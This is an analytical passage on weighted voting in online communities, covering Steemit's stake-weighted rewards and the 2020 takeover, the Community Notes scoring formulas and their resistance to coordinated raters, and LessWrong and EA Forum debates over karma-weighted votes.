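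Locked-up stakes did not stop Steemit members from selling their votes. Steemit had argued that these stakes gave members a financial reason to vote for whatever would make the platform more valuable in the long run. But a holder with 1% of the stake bears only about 1% of any fall in the currency's value and keeps the whole fee for a sold vote. The holders with the most influence could therefore gain by ignoring their own opinion of a post.

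Mishra's *Decentralized Blockchain Governance and Collusion* found that authors who bought votes earned $29 more a week than those who didn't. The most productive authors gained the most, while unproductive ones might not recover their costs. Vote buyers stayed on the platform longer but gradually contributed less, and the overall quality of contributions fell as more authors bought votes. Capture requires that the system's results get worse, and this drop in quality is the closest thing to evidence of that in Steemit's records, though other changes on the platform may have contributed to it.

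Besides vote buying, *Financial Incentives in Crowdsourced Content Curation* (Mosteiro, 2018) lists problems such as self-voting, groups of members who vote for one another, weak moderation and the danger of censorship.

### When honest votes produce the right order

Even without bought votes, stake-weighted voting may rank posts badly. *A Puff of Steem* (Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues, 2019) works out when a simplified Steemit would put posts in the right order. In its model, a number between 0 and 1 represents how much each voter likes a post, and the post's quality is the sum of these numbers. Honest voters look at the posts near the top of the list and vote for the one they like most, with a strength that matches how much they like it. They then wait before voting for another.

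Kiayias and colleagues proved that the final ranking always matches the order of quality if two conditions hold. All voters must have the same stake, and they must have time to regain full voting power between votes:

rounds − 1 ≥ (posts − 1) × rounds needed to regrow one full vote

A round lasts three seconds, so the seven-day voting period has 201,600 rounds. Regrowing a full vote takes 2,895 rounds, or about 2.4 hours. The second condition therefore holds for up to 70 posts. If either condition fails, honest voting puts the wrong post first for at least one set of posts.

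A simplified version of their counterexample shows why stakes must be equal. Rosa has two units of stake and Sam has one.

| | Rosa likes it | Sam likes it | Quality | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Post B | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

Post B has the higher quality, but Post A wins because Rosa's opinion counts twice. The proof shows that such mistakes are possible, but not how often they happen. It also defines quality as the sum of everyone's opinions, counted equally. If Rosa were the better judge, the weighted result might be better, but the model cannot represent that.

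In the simulations, everyone had the same stake. With 270 honest voters and 70 posts, the final order was perfect, though most of the improvement came at the very end. With 300 voters and 100 posts, only the top three posts were in the right order.

Kiayias and colleagues then added selfish voters to a group of 100 honest ones. The selfish voters supported only one post, which nobody liked and which started at the bottom of a list of 100. With even one selfish voter, the final ranking had very few posts in the correct order before the first mistake, though readers might hardly have noticed the difference. With about 50, the bad post overtook all the others. These voters were only a third of the total, but they concentrated on one post while the honest voters spread their votes over the rest. On Steemit, one person with as much stake as 50 ordinary members would have the same voting weight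 as that group.

### How the founders acquired their stake

Stakes were very unequal from the first week. Steem dates its first block of records to 24 March 2016. According to *Steem History*, the notes published with the software promised "No Pre-mine", which usually means that founders don't create coins for themselves before the public can take part. Outsiders could mine STEEM, earning new coins by having their computers solve puzzles, but the company behind the site mined most of it. Steemit's *STEEM Launch & Sale* puts the company's share at about 60% of the available coins on the first day and over 80% in the first week, or more than 320,000 STEEM. The company gave 53,000 of these to six founders and locked up the rest.

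*Ninja Mining*, a member's defence of the launch, points out that the company announced it on a public forum. The first attempt failed, and the company restarted the launch a day later with 30 minutes' notice. By the company's count, more than two dozen people were mining within hours. Outsiders could therefore compete, but only if they heard about the launch in time and were willing to run untested software. Their reward depended on speed and computing power, not on whether they could recognise a good post.

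After the first week, the rules protected existing holders. For every STEEM that went to a miner, nine went to members with locked-up coins, in proportion to their stakes. If only the company and its founders had locked up coins, their share of all STEEM would have risen from 80% towards 90%. Anyone could lock up coins to claim part of this income, but these insiders started with most of the stake.

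Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0*, measured how long early users' advantage lasted. In the first week, locking up one STEEM gave a user 1,000,000 units of voting stake. From December 2016 it gave about 2,000. Much of this 500-fold difference offset the rapid creation of new coins, since one STEEM was a much larger share of the total in the first week. Even so, latecomers found it very hard to catch up. One member who had invested mainly during that week still had 39 times as much voting stake in month 48 as a later member who had gradually locked up more than ten times as many coins.

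The company also planned to reduce its own share. It said in its launch statement that it would withdraw about 1% of its stake a week until it held less than a quarter of the total, give half of the withdrawn coins to new users and sell the rest. By early 2020, the founding stake was down to about 20% of all STEEM, which was still enough to matter a great deal when the company changed hands.

### The squared reward rule

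For its first year of payouts, Steemit divided the pool by a rule that greatly favoured large holders. According to *Reward Curve Deep Dive*, by vandeberg, a senior developer at the company, the original software calculated each post's claim on the pool by cubing the total vote weight on the post. Steemit replaced cubing with squaring before the first payouts on 4 July 2016, and made claims directly proportional to vote weight on 20 June 2017. It later proposed a fourth rule, n² ÷ (n + 1), where n is the total vote weight on a post. The table compares the claims of three posts under each rule.

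| Total vote weight on the post | Cubed | Squared | Proportional | n² ÷ (n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 99.0 |

*An Opponent of the Exponent*, a member's argument for the proportional rule, explains that under squaring, a member with ten times another's stake had a vote worth a hundred times as much on a new post. If both members voted for their own posts, the ratio between their stakes would therefore grow with every payout, as the head-start model predicts when g is 2. Under the proportional rule, the ratio would stay the same.

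Squaring also rewarded people for following large holders. A one-unit vote on a post with no votes added 1 to its claim, but the same vote on a post that already had 100 units added 201. A small holder therefore affected payouts far more by joining a large holder than by supporting an overlooked author.

clayop, in *How Much Do Whales Influences on Rewards?*, calculated how much influence large holders had between 16 August and 8 September 2016. Leaving out the company's own stake, the ten most influential accounts had 22% of the stake but directed about 60% of author rewards. The top three directed about 35% with less than 10% of the stake.

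clayop blames the squared rule, but differences in activity must explain part of the gap. When many members don't vote, those who do have more than their share of influence under any rule. The account with the largest holding among the top 30 had 5.7% of the stake but directed only 1.5% of rewards, apparently because it used its votes sparingly. The figures don't show how far the top ten's influence would have fallen under a proportional rule with the same votes.

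The blockchain's operators, who owed their positions largely to big holders, agreed to the proportional rule. This suggests that large holders did not always block reforms that would reduce their advantage. Income inequality fell after the change, according to vandeberg, who gives no figures.

In *From whales to minnows*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied how members responded to a change designed to make Steemit's rewards fairer, presumably this one. Members wrote more posts afterwards, but the increase was smaller among those with more capital or a higher reputation. This suggests that the old rewards had discouraged less established members. More posts don't necessarily mean better posts or a better ranking, however. New sign-ups had also surged with cryptocurrency prices between April and June 2017, so any before-and-after comparison has to separate the new rule's effect from the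 boom's.

The proportional rule made it easier to hide self-voting. Other members can easily spot large self-votes on a single post. Under the squared rule, someone with 100 units had a claim of 10,000 if they put them all on one post, but only 1,000 if they spread them evenly over ten posts through ten accounts. Under the proportional rule, the claim was 100 either way, so they could spread their votes without reducing it.

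The n² ÷ (n + 1) rule was meant to restore the penalty for scattering small votes without letting the advantage of large ones keep growing. A hundred separate one-unit votes would have a combined claim of 50, compared with 99 for a single post with 100 units. But the formula would halve the claim of a newcomer's honest post with one small supporter, just as it would for a scattered self-vote.

### Who chose the operators

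Large holders also had a strong influence on who ran the system. Twenty-one operators, called witnesses, process Steemit's records, and 17 of them must approve any rule change. Members elect 20 of the 21 with votes weighted by stake. Each member can vote for up to 30 candidates, and each vote carries the full weight of that member's stake. Members can also let someone else vote on their behalf.

In Li and Palanisamy's snapshot from the end of August 2018, the most powerful voter controlled stake worth $19.8 million, all of which belonged to another member. The second most powerful, a currency exchange, controlled $12.1 million. Nineteen of the top 20 candidates had support from at least two of the three most powerful voters. The top two voters had 18 candidates in common, all of whom ranked in the top 30. This may partly be because large holders backed candidates who were popular anyway,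 but votes with this much weight must have affected the result.

The same people also tended to stay in office. During the last eight months of the data, 18 operators held 17 of the 21 seats between them. They may have stayed because they did the job well. Li and Palanisamy found that most of the leading operators and voters had sent one another money, which makes it less likely that they checked each other independently.

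Low turnout gave the largest holders even more influence. *Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains* (Li, Xu and Duan, 2023) examined three leading blockchains with elections of this kind. Almost half of the coins had never been used to vote, and some voters could change the result alone.

### The takeover of 2020

In early 2020, Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called TRON, bought the company behind Steemit and with it the founding stake. The company had promised never to use this stake in elections, but Li, Palanisamy and colleagues point out in *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* that Sun had made no such commitment. The elected operators therefore changed the software to stop five accounts connected with the stake from voting or moving their coins.

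On 2 March, new operators replaced all 20 elected ones within an hour and lifted the restrictions. Li, Xu and colleagues traced the change to eight accounts that suddenly backed the same list of candidates through the same representative. Three belonged to the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, and three were among the accounts that the old operators had restricted. Seven of the eight had never voted in an election before, and the eighth, the company's main account, had last voted in 2016.

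The exchanges had voted with coins that belonged to their customers. The Block's *Tron takeover?* quotes Ethereum blockchain co-founder Vitalik Buterin calling this "the first big instance of a 'de facto bribe attack' on coin voting". In this view, customers gave up their votes in return for the convenience of keeping their coins at an exchange. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes immediately afterwards, and Poloniex about two and a half months later.

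To measure the effect, Li, Xu and colleagues divided the credit for each operator's work among the voters who had supported that operator, in proportion to their stakes. Before the takeover, the 49 most powerful voters, on a site with more than a million accounts, held just over half of the total credit. Around the day of the takeover, the number of voters needed to hold more than half fell to 2.

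This sudden change was possible because each holder can give full weight to 30 candidates, so a group with 51% of the votes can win all 20 seats. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest allowing only one vote per holder. Opponents could then concentrate their stake on four candidates, enough to deny the attackers the 17 approvals they need. To prevent that, the attackers would need more than 17 votes for every 4 their opponents cast, or about 81% of all votes.

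The displaced operators started a copy of the blockchain, called Hive, on 20 March. Most members kept the same balances, but Hive left out the founding stake. It also added a 30-day wait before newly locked-up coins counted in elections, according to ForkLog. The wait gives members time to react to a sudden attack, though it wouldn't stop a patient buyer. After the split, it took 29 voters to account for half of the total on Hive and 5 on Steem.

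Hive cancelled the largest early advantage but copied everyone else's stakes, including those of other members who had joined in the first weeks. Members who objected to the takeover could at least leave without losing their standing, which is rarely possible on an ordinary forum. The takeover was a fight over who could change the rules, including those that turn votes into money and vote weight, and it didn't test how well either group would rank posts.

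### Mined, bought and earned power

A unit of stake carries the same vote weight however its owner acquired it. Stake mined early is the clearest case of early-member advantage. The founding stake came from a few days of mining in March 2016, and four years later Sun bought it and used it to help replace the site's elected operators. An early holder can transfer this advantage to a stranger, whereas reputation normally loses its force when its owner leaves.

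Because stake can be bought, a rich newcomer can match a veteran's stake in a day. This weakens early members' advantage but replaces it with one based on wealth, which is no better evidence of judgement than early membership. Someone without much money has to earn stake through posts and votes, which was possible to some extent. Li and Palanisamy found that many authors had earned more than $10 while holding less than the recommended minimum stake, worth about $12.50. But authors' earnings depended mainly on votes from people who already had stake, and tended to rise with the author's own holding.

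The blockchain records purchases and rewards separately, so researchers could calculate how much of the voting weight on posts came from each. They could then compare the votes backed by mined, bought and earned stake on the same posts. That would show them whether earned stake is a better sign of judgement, which they can't tell from total holdings alone.

Reddit tried to separate earned from bought power with Moons, the tokens of its cryptocurrency community. From 2020, members earned Moons when their posts and comments received up-votes. Earned Moons gave their owners extra weight in polls about how to run the community, but bought Moons did not. Votes on posts still counted equally, so Moons did not create Steemit's loop, in which a heavy vote on a post helps to produce more heavy votes.

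Under the Moons rule, the exchanges that helped Sun would have had no voting weight, because their coins came from customers' deposits. But the rule might not have stopped Sun from voting with the founding stake. He bought the company along with its accounts, so the coins would still have been in the accounts that mined them. A site that counts only earned tokens must therefore also decide whether early mining counts as earning and what happens when an account changes owner.

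Moons also kept some of the financial temptation, because exchanges listed the token despite Reddit's ban on buying and selling it, which gave up-votes a cash value. Reddit ended the programme in late 2023, saying that it couldn't expand it widely and citing regulatory problems. According to The Block's *Reddit admins set to reduce moons supply by over 30%* (2023), transaction records indicated that at least two of the community's moderators had sold large amounts before the announcement.

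## Community Notes: testing rater weights on past ratings

Community Notes is X's system of volunteer-written notes on misleading posts. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Nobody can buy influence or build up heavier votes as karma. X publishes the ratings and the scoring software, so researchers can give some raters more weight, rescore old notes and see which ones would have appeared.

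### Earning the right to write

Contributors can rate notes as soon as they join, but they have to earn the right to write them. In 2022, Twitter, as X was then called, announced that new contributors would start with a "Rating Impact" of zero and could write notes once it reached five. According to Social Media Today, the score rises when someone rates a note before it has a status and the eventual status matches the rating. Contributors therefore have to predict a note's status to earn points, rather than copy a known result.

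The rule first applied only to newcomers, but Twitter later extended it to everyone, including the early contributors who had been exempt. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes Twitter's explanation that the rule had "increased average note quality so much".

Raters face a similar test. According to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, the scoring software excludes raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the notes' outcomes. Raters who pass get no extra weight for a long record of good ratings.

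### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Meta, which runs a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, explains the idea with a contributor called Maria, who usually doesn't find notes on football videos helpful. If she does find one helpful, that suggests the note will help more kinds of people.

The software turns this idea into an equation. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and the software predicts each one as

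rating = m + a + q + x · y

Here m is a baseline for all ratings, a is the rater's generosity, and q is the note's helpfulness apart from viewpoint. The rater's viewpoint is x and the note's is y. Both can be positive or negative, so their product raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings, without any data on raters' politics. People who tend to rate alike end up with similar values of x.

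A note normally needs a q of at least 0.40 and a y between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass several other checks. Suppose m is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (a = 0), and each rater has a viewpoint of either 0.5 or −0.5.

| | "Helpful" ratings from viewpoint 0.5 | "Helpful" ratings from viewpoint −0.5 | Helpful minus not helpful | q | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 20 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
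| Note B | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 16 | 0.7 | 0 |

For Note A, q + 0.5y must equal 0.8 to match one side's ratings and q − 0.5y must equal −0.2 to match the other's, so q is 0.3 and y is 1. Plain voting would put Note A first because it has 30 supporters to Note B's 18, but Community Notes would publish Note B and keep Note A hidden. Another thousand supporters from the same side would leave Note A's q close to 0.3.

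The real software also pulls every value towards zero to limit the influence of a few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this affects q about as much as adding nine neutral ratings. That would lower Note A's q to 0.27 and Note B's to 0.48. If Note B had only ten ratings, nine of them favourable, its q would be 0.37 and it would have to wait for more ratings.

This makes it hard for one faction to promote its favourite notes, but it also lets either side block a note, even a correct one. The equation measures agreement, not accuracy, so if both sides share a mistaken belief, their agreement will still count as a sign of quality. It also models only one dimension of disagreement.

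In data up to January 2025, 88% of 1.85 million notes were still undecided, with the status "needs more ratings", according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Published notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, when most of the people who will see the post have already seen it. Researchers therefore want to get more information from each rating.

### A quality weight for each rater

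Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add one number per rater, w, which measures how closely that person's ratings follow the quality of notes:

rating = m + a + w · q + x · y

The existing formula is the case where w is 1 for everyone. To estimate w, the software subtracts m, a and x · y from each rating and calls the remainder d. It then compares d with the current q of every note the person has rated:

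w = (sum of d · q + λ) ÷ (sum of q² + λ)

with a minimum of zero. The constant λ, about 2.2 in their data, keeps w near 1 until there is enough evidence to move it. The software then calculates each note's q again, giving more influence to raters with a higher w, and repeats the process.

Suppose someone has rated 100 notes, half with a q of 0.3 and half with a q of −0.3. If d matches q every time, w stays at 1. If the person rates at random, w falls to about 0.2, though after only ten random ratings it would still be about 0.7. Newcomers start with ordinary influence and lose it if their ratings contain little information, whereas the influence limiter starts them near zero. Goyal and colleagues note that their formula could also start people at zero, which would resist manipulation better but delay decisions on new notes.

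The test of the formula used 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes by 412,000 people, from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The resulting weights were fairly equal. The lowest 1% of raters had less than about half the ordinary weight, and the highest 1% had at least 1.45 times the ordinary weight. The ratio between those cutoffs is about three to one, compared with 16 to one for LessWrong's strong votes.

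The weights also seem to measure something stable. The researchers randomly split each person's ratings into two halves and estimated quality sensitivity from each half. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.41 overall and 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings. So it is hard to tell good raters from bad ones on a site where most people rate only occasionally.

To measure speed, Goyal and colleagues fitted both formulas to the ratings made before a date in October 2024 and kept the resulting rater values fixed. They then scored new notes using small random samples of each note's ratings. The weighted formula needed 27% fewer ratings to match the existing formula's accuracy with 20 ratings, and 40% fewer to match its accuracy with 160. Across the sample sizes tested, the reduction ranged from 26% to 40%.

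"Accuracy" here means closeness to the score that the same formula gave a few days later. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a formula could pass this test by settling quickly on the wrong answer. The test also covered only notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, while most notes waiting for a decision get far fewer.

### Blocs, coin tosses and constant ratings

Goyal and colleagues then replaced the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 active raters. A third of them voted only by viewpoint, a third rated at random and a third marked every note helpful. The corrupted raters' average weight fell to between 0.48 and 0.62, while honest raters averaged 1.00 to 1.12. In a random pair of one honest and one corrupted rater, the corrupted one would have the lower weight about 96% of the time. This remained true even when more than half of the active raters were corrupted, probably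 because their errors didn't all push the same notes in the same direction.

Organised groups were harder to stop. In another test, 100 groups of established raters each gave the lowest rating to good notes from the opposite viewpoint. Each group targeted as many notes as it had members.

| People in each group | Reduction in the squared shift of targeted notes' scores, compared with the existing formula |
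|---|---|
| 10 | 8% |
| 20 | 29% |
| 40 | 39% |
| 80 | 31% |

Squaring the shifts makes the improvement look larger. The typical shift fell by about 22% at best, so the attacks still had most of their effect.

The formula gave the least protection when each attacker rated only ten targets. This fits a warning from Goyal and colleagues that someone could build a reputation by rating honestly for a long time and then use it on a few notes. In the example above, if a person with 500 good ratings then gave ten good notes the lowest rating, their weight would fall only from 1 to about 0.94. Goyal and colleagues haven't proved any limit on the damage such a person could do. They suggest giving recent ratings more weight, which would make an old reputation less useful.

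They also warn that a coordinated group can shift the notes' scores, which are the benchmark for every rater's weight. Johnson's design for AI agents has the same weakness.

Goyal and colleagues also generated artificial ratings for notes whose true quality they knew. Their formula reduced the error in the notes' scores by about 6% when everyone was honest and by 37% when half the raters ignored quality. This shows that the formula can bring scores closer to the notes' true quality, not just to its own results. But the bad raters in this test didn't work together, so it provides little evidence about how the formula would perform if a group took over the benchmark.

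### When a group shifts the benchmark

Truong and colleagues simulated this problem with the 2025 version of X's software, which predates the newest safeguards. They created 10,750 raters, 20,000 notes of known quality, and about 1.8 million ratings distributed much as on the real site. Some of the raters then began marking helpful notes with a particular viewpoint as unhelpful.

When these raters made up about 20% of the total, none of the helpful notes they targeted appeared, while other notes were unaffected. The share needed to suppress at least 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarised raters were and whether they preferred to rate notes from their own side or the other. Bad raters who worked independently and down-rated every helpful note could break the system when they made up about 12% of raters.

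The two-thirds filter removed most bad raters while they were rare. Once they made up more than about 12% of raters, they changed so many outcomes that their ratings matched the results, and the filter no longer removed them.

The simulation spread bad raters randomly over all the notes, and 5% of raters on the real site would be more than 50,000 people. A real group can attack with far fewer people by concentrating on a few notes, where it would make up a large share of the raters.

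There is some evidence that people try this. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a public note as unhelpful. The note lost its helpful status after about a day. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, though other people might have rejected the note anyway. Researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism institute, found at least twenty other appeals from this channel and a second one.

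A more careful group could try to fake agreement between opposing sides. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, showed in simulations that coordinated accounts could build rating histories that make them appear to hold different views. For a minority of lower-scoring notes, a few such accounts could then push the main formula's score over the threshold.

X responded by recalculating each note's score using only ratings that it asked contributors to give. If the new score differs too much from the ordinary one, the note can't appear. Another safeguard recalculates the score without the most active 0.1% of raters and, if it falls too low, holds the note back for more ratings. A forum with ordinary up- and down-votes could use both safeguards, since neither requires an estimate of anyone's viewpoint.

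### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte cites Truong and colleagues' simulations, but his proposal mainly addresses delay. Of about 530,000 undecided notes that met X's other main conditions, 34% had favourable enough ratings but too few of them. Many of these had already stopped receiving ratings, so they would probably never have appeared.

His rule compares a new note with notes that X published in the past. It divides raters into two sides by viewpoint and uses four measures for each side: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters and the number of raters with strong views. A note appears if it meets all of these conditions:

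- It does at least as well as five published notes on all eight measures.
- No note that X rejected does at least as well as it does on all eight.
- It has a minimum amount of support.
- It would still pass after one more strongly negative rating.

Suppose five published notes each had a support score of 4 and an opposition score of 1 on both sides. A new note with support of 5 and opposition of 0.5 on both sides beats them on these measures. A note with support of 20 and opposition of 1.1 doesn't, because its opposition is slightly higher than theirs, so it would need other precedents.

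Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. It would have published 105,019 notes, compared with the 91,670 that X published. Its total included about 75% of X's published notes and 35,945 that X hadn't published. For notes published by both, the rule was a median of 0.9 hours earlier. The average lead was 9.3 hours because X took a very long time to publish some notes.

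To check quality, Laprevotte used ratings that he had left out of the rule, from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random. These ratings were favourable 85.8% of the time for notes that only the rule published, 86.5% for notes that only X published, and 92.0% for notes that both published. This is a better test than comparing a formula with its own later scores, because the raters hadn't chosen the notes. But it still measures contributors' opinions, not whether the notes were correct.

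Adding the rule to X's existing system would make it harder for accounts to suppress notes but easier to promote them. In simulations, one established account could remove 5.6% of the published notes it targeted, down from 24.4%. But five established accounts could get 17.7% of the undecided notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%. A stricter version of the rule lowered that figure to 11.9%, but it added only about 20,000 notes and reduced the median lead to ten minutes.

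### How people change once scores matter

These replays show how many notes a formula would have published, how quickly, and how far a group could have moved the results, but not how people would have rated notes if the formula had been in use. Contributors who knew their weight depended on matching the consensus might have rated more carefully, copied the majority or avoided difficult notes. Publishing a note earlier would also have changed who saw and rated it.

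The closest evidence on this comes from the introduction of Rating Impact in September 2022. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimated contributors' viewpoints before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre. In the 12 weeks after the change, the share of minority raters' ratings that went to notes on controversial subjects also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

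New members could explain part of the shift in viewpoints, but the researchers also followed 1,202 people who were active both before and after the change. The correlation between these people's ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. This is consistent with people starting to rate less by their own opinion and more by the result they expected.

The evidence for that explanation is only moderate. Twitter relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, and in October it began showing notes to all US users. Either change could have affected which notes people saw and how they rated them. Alimohammadi and colleagues had no comparable group of contributors unaffected by the new rule.

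They also built a model in which a person's rating is a compromise:

rating given = c · own opinion + (1 − c) · expected outcome

If c is 0.6, someone who thinks a note deserves a 1 but expects the majority to give it a 0 will report 0.6. The software uses only the reported ratings, so it underestimates the size of the minority and places some of its milder members on the majority side. This is a particular problem for Community Notes, because it has to identify opposing sides before it can check whether they agree.

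Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings are consistent, even if they consistently disagree with the majority. On past data, this reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28% and the average error by 6%. Goyal and colleagues examined a similar scheme and found that it gave the most weight to people with extreme viewpoints, because strict partisans are easy to predict, so better predictions are weak evidence of better judgement. Neither team has tested how contributors would respond to its formula.

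X could test this by applying a new weight rule to a random group of contributors and telling them about it. If they then avoided controversial notes or voted with the majority more often than other contributors did, the rule would be a likely cause.

### Do early raters set the standard?

Early raters could shape the standard by which later raters are judged. Newcomers earn Rating Impact by matching outcomes that existing raters largely determine, and the two-thirds filter can remove raters who disagree with those outcomes too often. Goyal and colleagues' formula has a similar loop, since a newcomer's weight depends on scores that earlier raters helped set.

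In Laprevotte's test of the precedent rule, the precedents were all notes written before 10 November 2025, and people who began rating after that date had no effect on the rule. A real site would have to update the raters' values regularly to include newcomers. Precedents also stay in force, and adding a published note can make the rule more lenient but never stricter. A few poor decisions in the early years could therefore keep letting weak notes through unless similar rejected notes blocked them.

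Other features of Community Notes limit early raters' control. X recalculates scores every hour from all the ratings, so later raters can change the estimates of earlier ones. A new rater who passes the filter has as much weight in the main formula as someone who joined in 2021. X had also gained more than a million raters by 2025, so the first members could keep much control only if they were exceptionally active or had influenced how others rate.

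Nobody seems to have measured how much influence early raters still have. Nudo and colleagues found that removing a few dozen of the most active raters could noticeably change which notes appeared, and that the most active raters were also more polarised. But the most active raters aren't necessarily the earliest. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared early members with new ones and found that the early members moved slightly further towards the majority after Rating Impact began. This suggests early members were adapting to the consensus, but it doesn't show who had created that consensus. New members may have moved less because they joined after the rule took effect and conformed from the start.

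Researchers could use the public data to test whether joining early matters apart from activity. They could remove everyone who joined in the first two years, run the software again and count how many decisions changed. They could then restore those people and repeat the test without an equally active group of later members with a similar mix of viewpoints. If removing the early group changed many more decisions, that would suggest joining early does matter. The test would still miss some of the early members' influence, because later members may have learned how to rate by watching which notes the early ones approved.

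## LessWrong and the EA Forum: members' arguments and a poll

Unlike X, LessWrong and the EA Forum don't reveal who cast which vote. Outsiders therefore can't recount old votes with different weights for different voters, and most of the evidence about the two forums comes from the people who run and use them.

### Why the forums keep weighted votes

Habryka, who helped rebuild LessWrong in 2017, thinks weighted voting has helped the site on average. His main concern is outsiders voting on posts that become popular. He argues that the most upvoted posts in a Reddit community often have little to do with its subject, because they reached Reddit's front page and people from outside the community voted on them. If regular members' votes count for more, scores are more stable and easier to interpret.

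Normal votes offer only limited protection of this kind because they are worth at most 2 points. If 40 veterans voted normally, 100 newcomers with one-point votes would outvote them, but 12 veterans with 9-point strong votes would outvote all 100 newcomers. The defence therefore relies on strong votes, which critics dislike more than any other part of the system.

Stan Pinsent, commenting on Howard's 2025 poll about weighted votes, thinks the system probably served the EA Forum well during its wave of newcomers in 2021 and 2022. Toby Tremlett, who works on the forum, adds that weighted votes help keep moderation sustainable, and that he usually agrees when members vote a post below zero. Another commenter, titotal, doubts that the forum needs weighted votes to manage moderation. It gets about 10 posts and 30 comments on a typical day, while volunteers moderate a Reddit community about Excel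 that is roughly three times as active. Jason replied that the forum also has to cope with sudden controversies, which are presumably not a problem for the Excel community. But he also asked for evidence that steep weights work better than milder ones, and nobody offered any.

Stricter moderation would also concentrate power. One EA Forum member pointed out that Reddit communities with excellent content, such as AskHistorians, tend to have strict moderators, but that relying on moderators gives more influence to whoever appoints them.

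The best evidence against capture by early members on LessWrong is that newcomers have gained influence. In a reply to Czynski's *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* (2021), an attack on the system, a member of the site's team listed eight writers who had arrived, earned a reputation and gone on to shape the site's culture. The same person called weighted karma "a strong bet on the current culture" and thought the bet was going fairly well. The list shows that newcomers could succeed, but not how many equally good writers gave up. Because existing members' votes helped decide who succeeded, the list also can't show whether people with unfamiliar views had the same chance.

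Some members cite the quality of discussion as evidence for weighted voting. Ebenezer Dukakis compared the EA Forum with a Reddit community on the same subject, where all votes count equally, and found the Reddit discussion "not great". He wasn't sure whether equal voting was the cause or whether the Reddit community had fewer committed participants.

### Activity and judgement

Critics argue that karma measures how much people take part, and some supporters of weighting partly agree. Stefan Schubert, who would like larger differences in voting power, wrote in the comments on *revisiting the karma system* that the forum rewards quantity more than it should. MichaelStJules, who had written the fifth-most comments on the forum, attributed his high karma mainly to many comments that had each received one or two ordinary up-votes.

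Members disagree more about whether more active users have better judgement. Guy Raveh argued that being active for a long time may show that someone knows what other members think, but not that they know much about the world. Arepo, who wrote the original post, objected that the forum covers many specialist subjects and that nobody would ask a prize-winning mathematician to teach improvised comedy. Schubert replied that many posts are fairly general, and that people whose votes count for more probably don't vote much on subjects they don't know.

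Denis, a supporter in Howard's poll, gave a better reason to trust experienced members. A useful post should often contain something new, and long-standing members can tell more easily than newcomers whether the forum has already discussed an idea many times. But this advantage applies only to judging originality, and they may be no better at spotting a mistake in an unfamiliar field.

Another supporter, Austin, compared the system to a market, because people gain influence through a good record of posting. But traders gain or lose money depending on whether their bets were right, while LessWrong members gain karma when other people like their posts and lose none for up-voting a bad one. The comparison would fit better if vote weight depended on the accuracy of past votes, as it does with the influence limiter.

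MichaelDickens, who opposes strong votes, has the impression that the most active members still up-vote too many shallow posts and dramatic arguments, though he said the typical member might be even worse. How the two groups compare matters most for the weight rule, but neither side had data on it.

### Do popular views reinforce themselves?

Howard worries mainly about groupthink, because people who hold popular opinions earn heavier votes. The earlier arithmetic suggests that this advantage compounds only weakly on these forums, but it doesn't account for members who down-vote opponents or drive them away.

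Bob Jacobs says that after he argued against "HBD", a label for claims about genetic differences between races, his older posts also lost votes and his own votes lost weight. He argues that people on an ordinary forum have little reason to go back and down-vote a rival's old posts, but that here they can reduce the rival's voting power by doing so. He has largely stopped using the forum.

Dukakis replied that the rules already ban retaliatory down-voting. Jacobs considers the ban unenforceable because administrators normally check who cast a vote only if they suspect a violation, such as mass down-voting. They could catch someone who down-voted dozens of a rival's posts, but would probably miss several people who each down-voted two or three. Jacobs's account is credible evidence that the incentive exists, but it is only a single report that members acted on it and doesn't show how common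 this is.

Supporters say that a serious problem would be visible by now. One of them, abrahamrowe, regularly sees controversial posts change people's minds without heavy down-votes. Rían O'M points out that the members with the most karma disagree with one another. Habryka, who has the second-highest total, is a prominent critic of CEA, which runs the forum. Their disagreement makes coordinated control less likely, though people who disagree about an organisation can still favour the same subjects and styles of argument.

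On its first day, Arepo's criticism of the system had fifteen up-votes, eight of them strong, and two down-votes. The extra karma raised Arepo's strong vote to 6 points and normal vote to 2. So members didn't punish this dissent, perhaps because many of them shared it.

When another member asked for examples of groupthink, Arepo said that any example would be hard to agree on, because people who share a belief think it is true and so don't regard it as groupthink. Arepo then suggested that many members had misread a well-known paper about the dangers of artificial intelligence, and that the community treated a cause's neglect by others as a separate reason to work on it, when neglect is only a rough guide to how much good more work would do. Even if both criticisms are right, they don't show that votes contributed to these beliefs.

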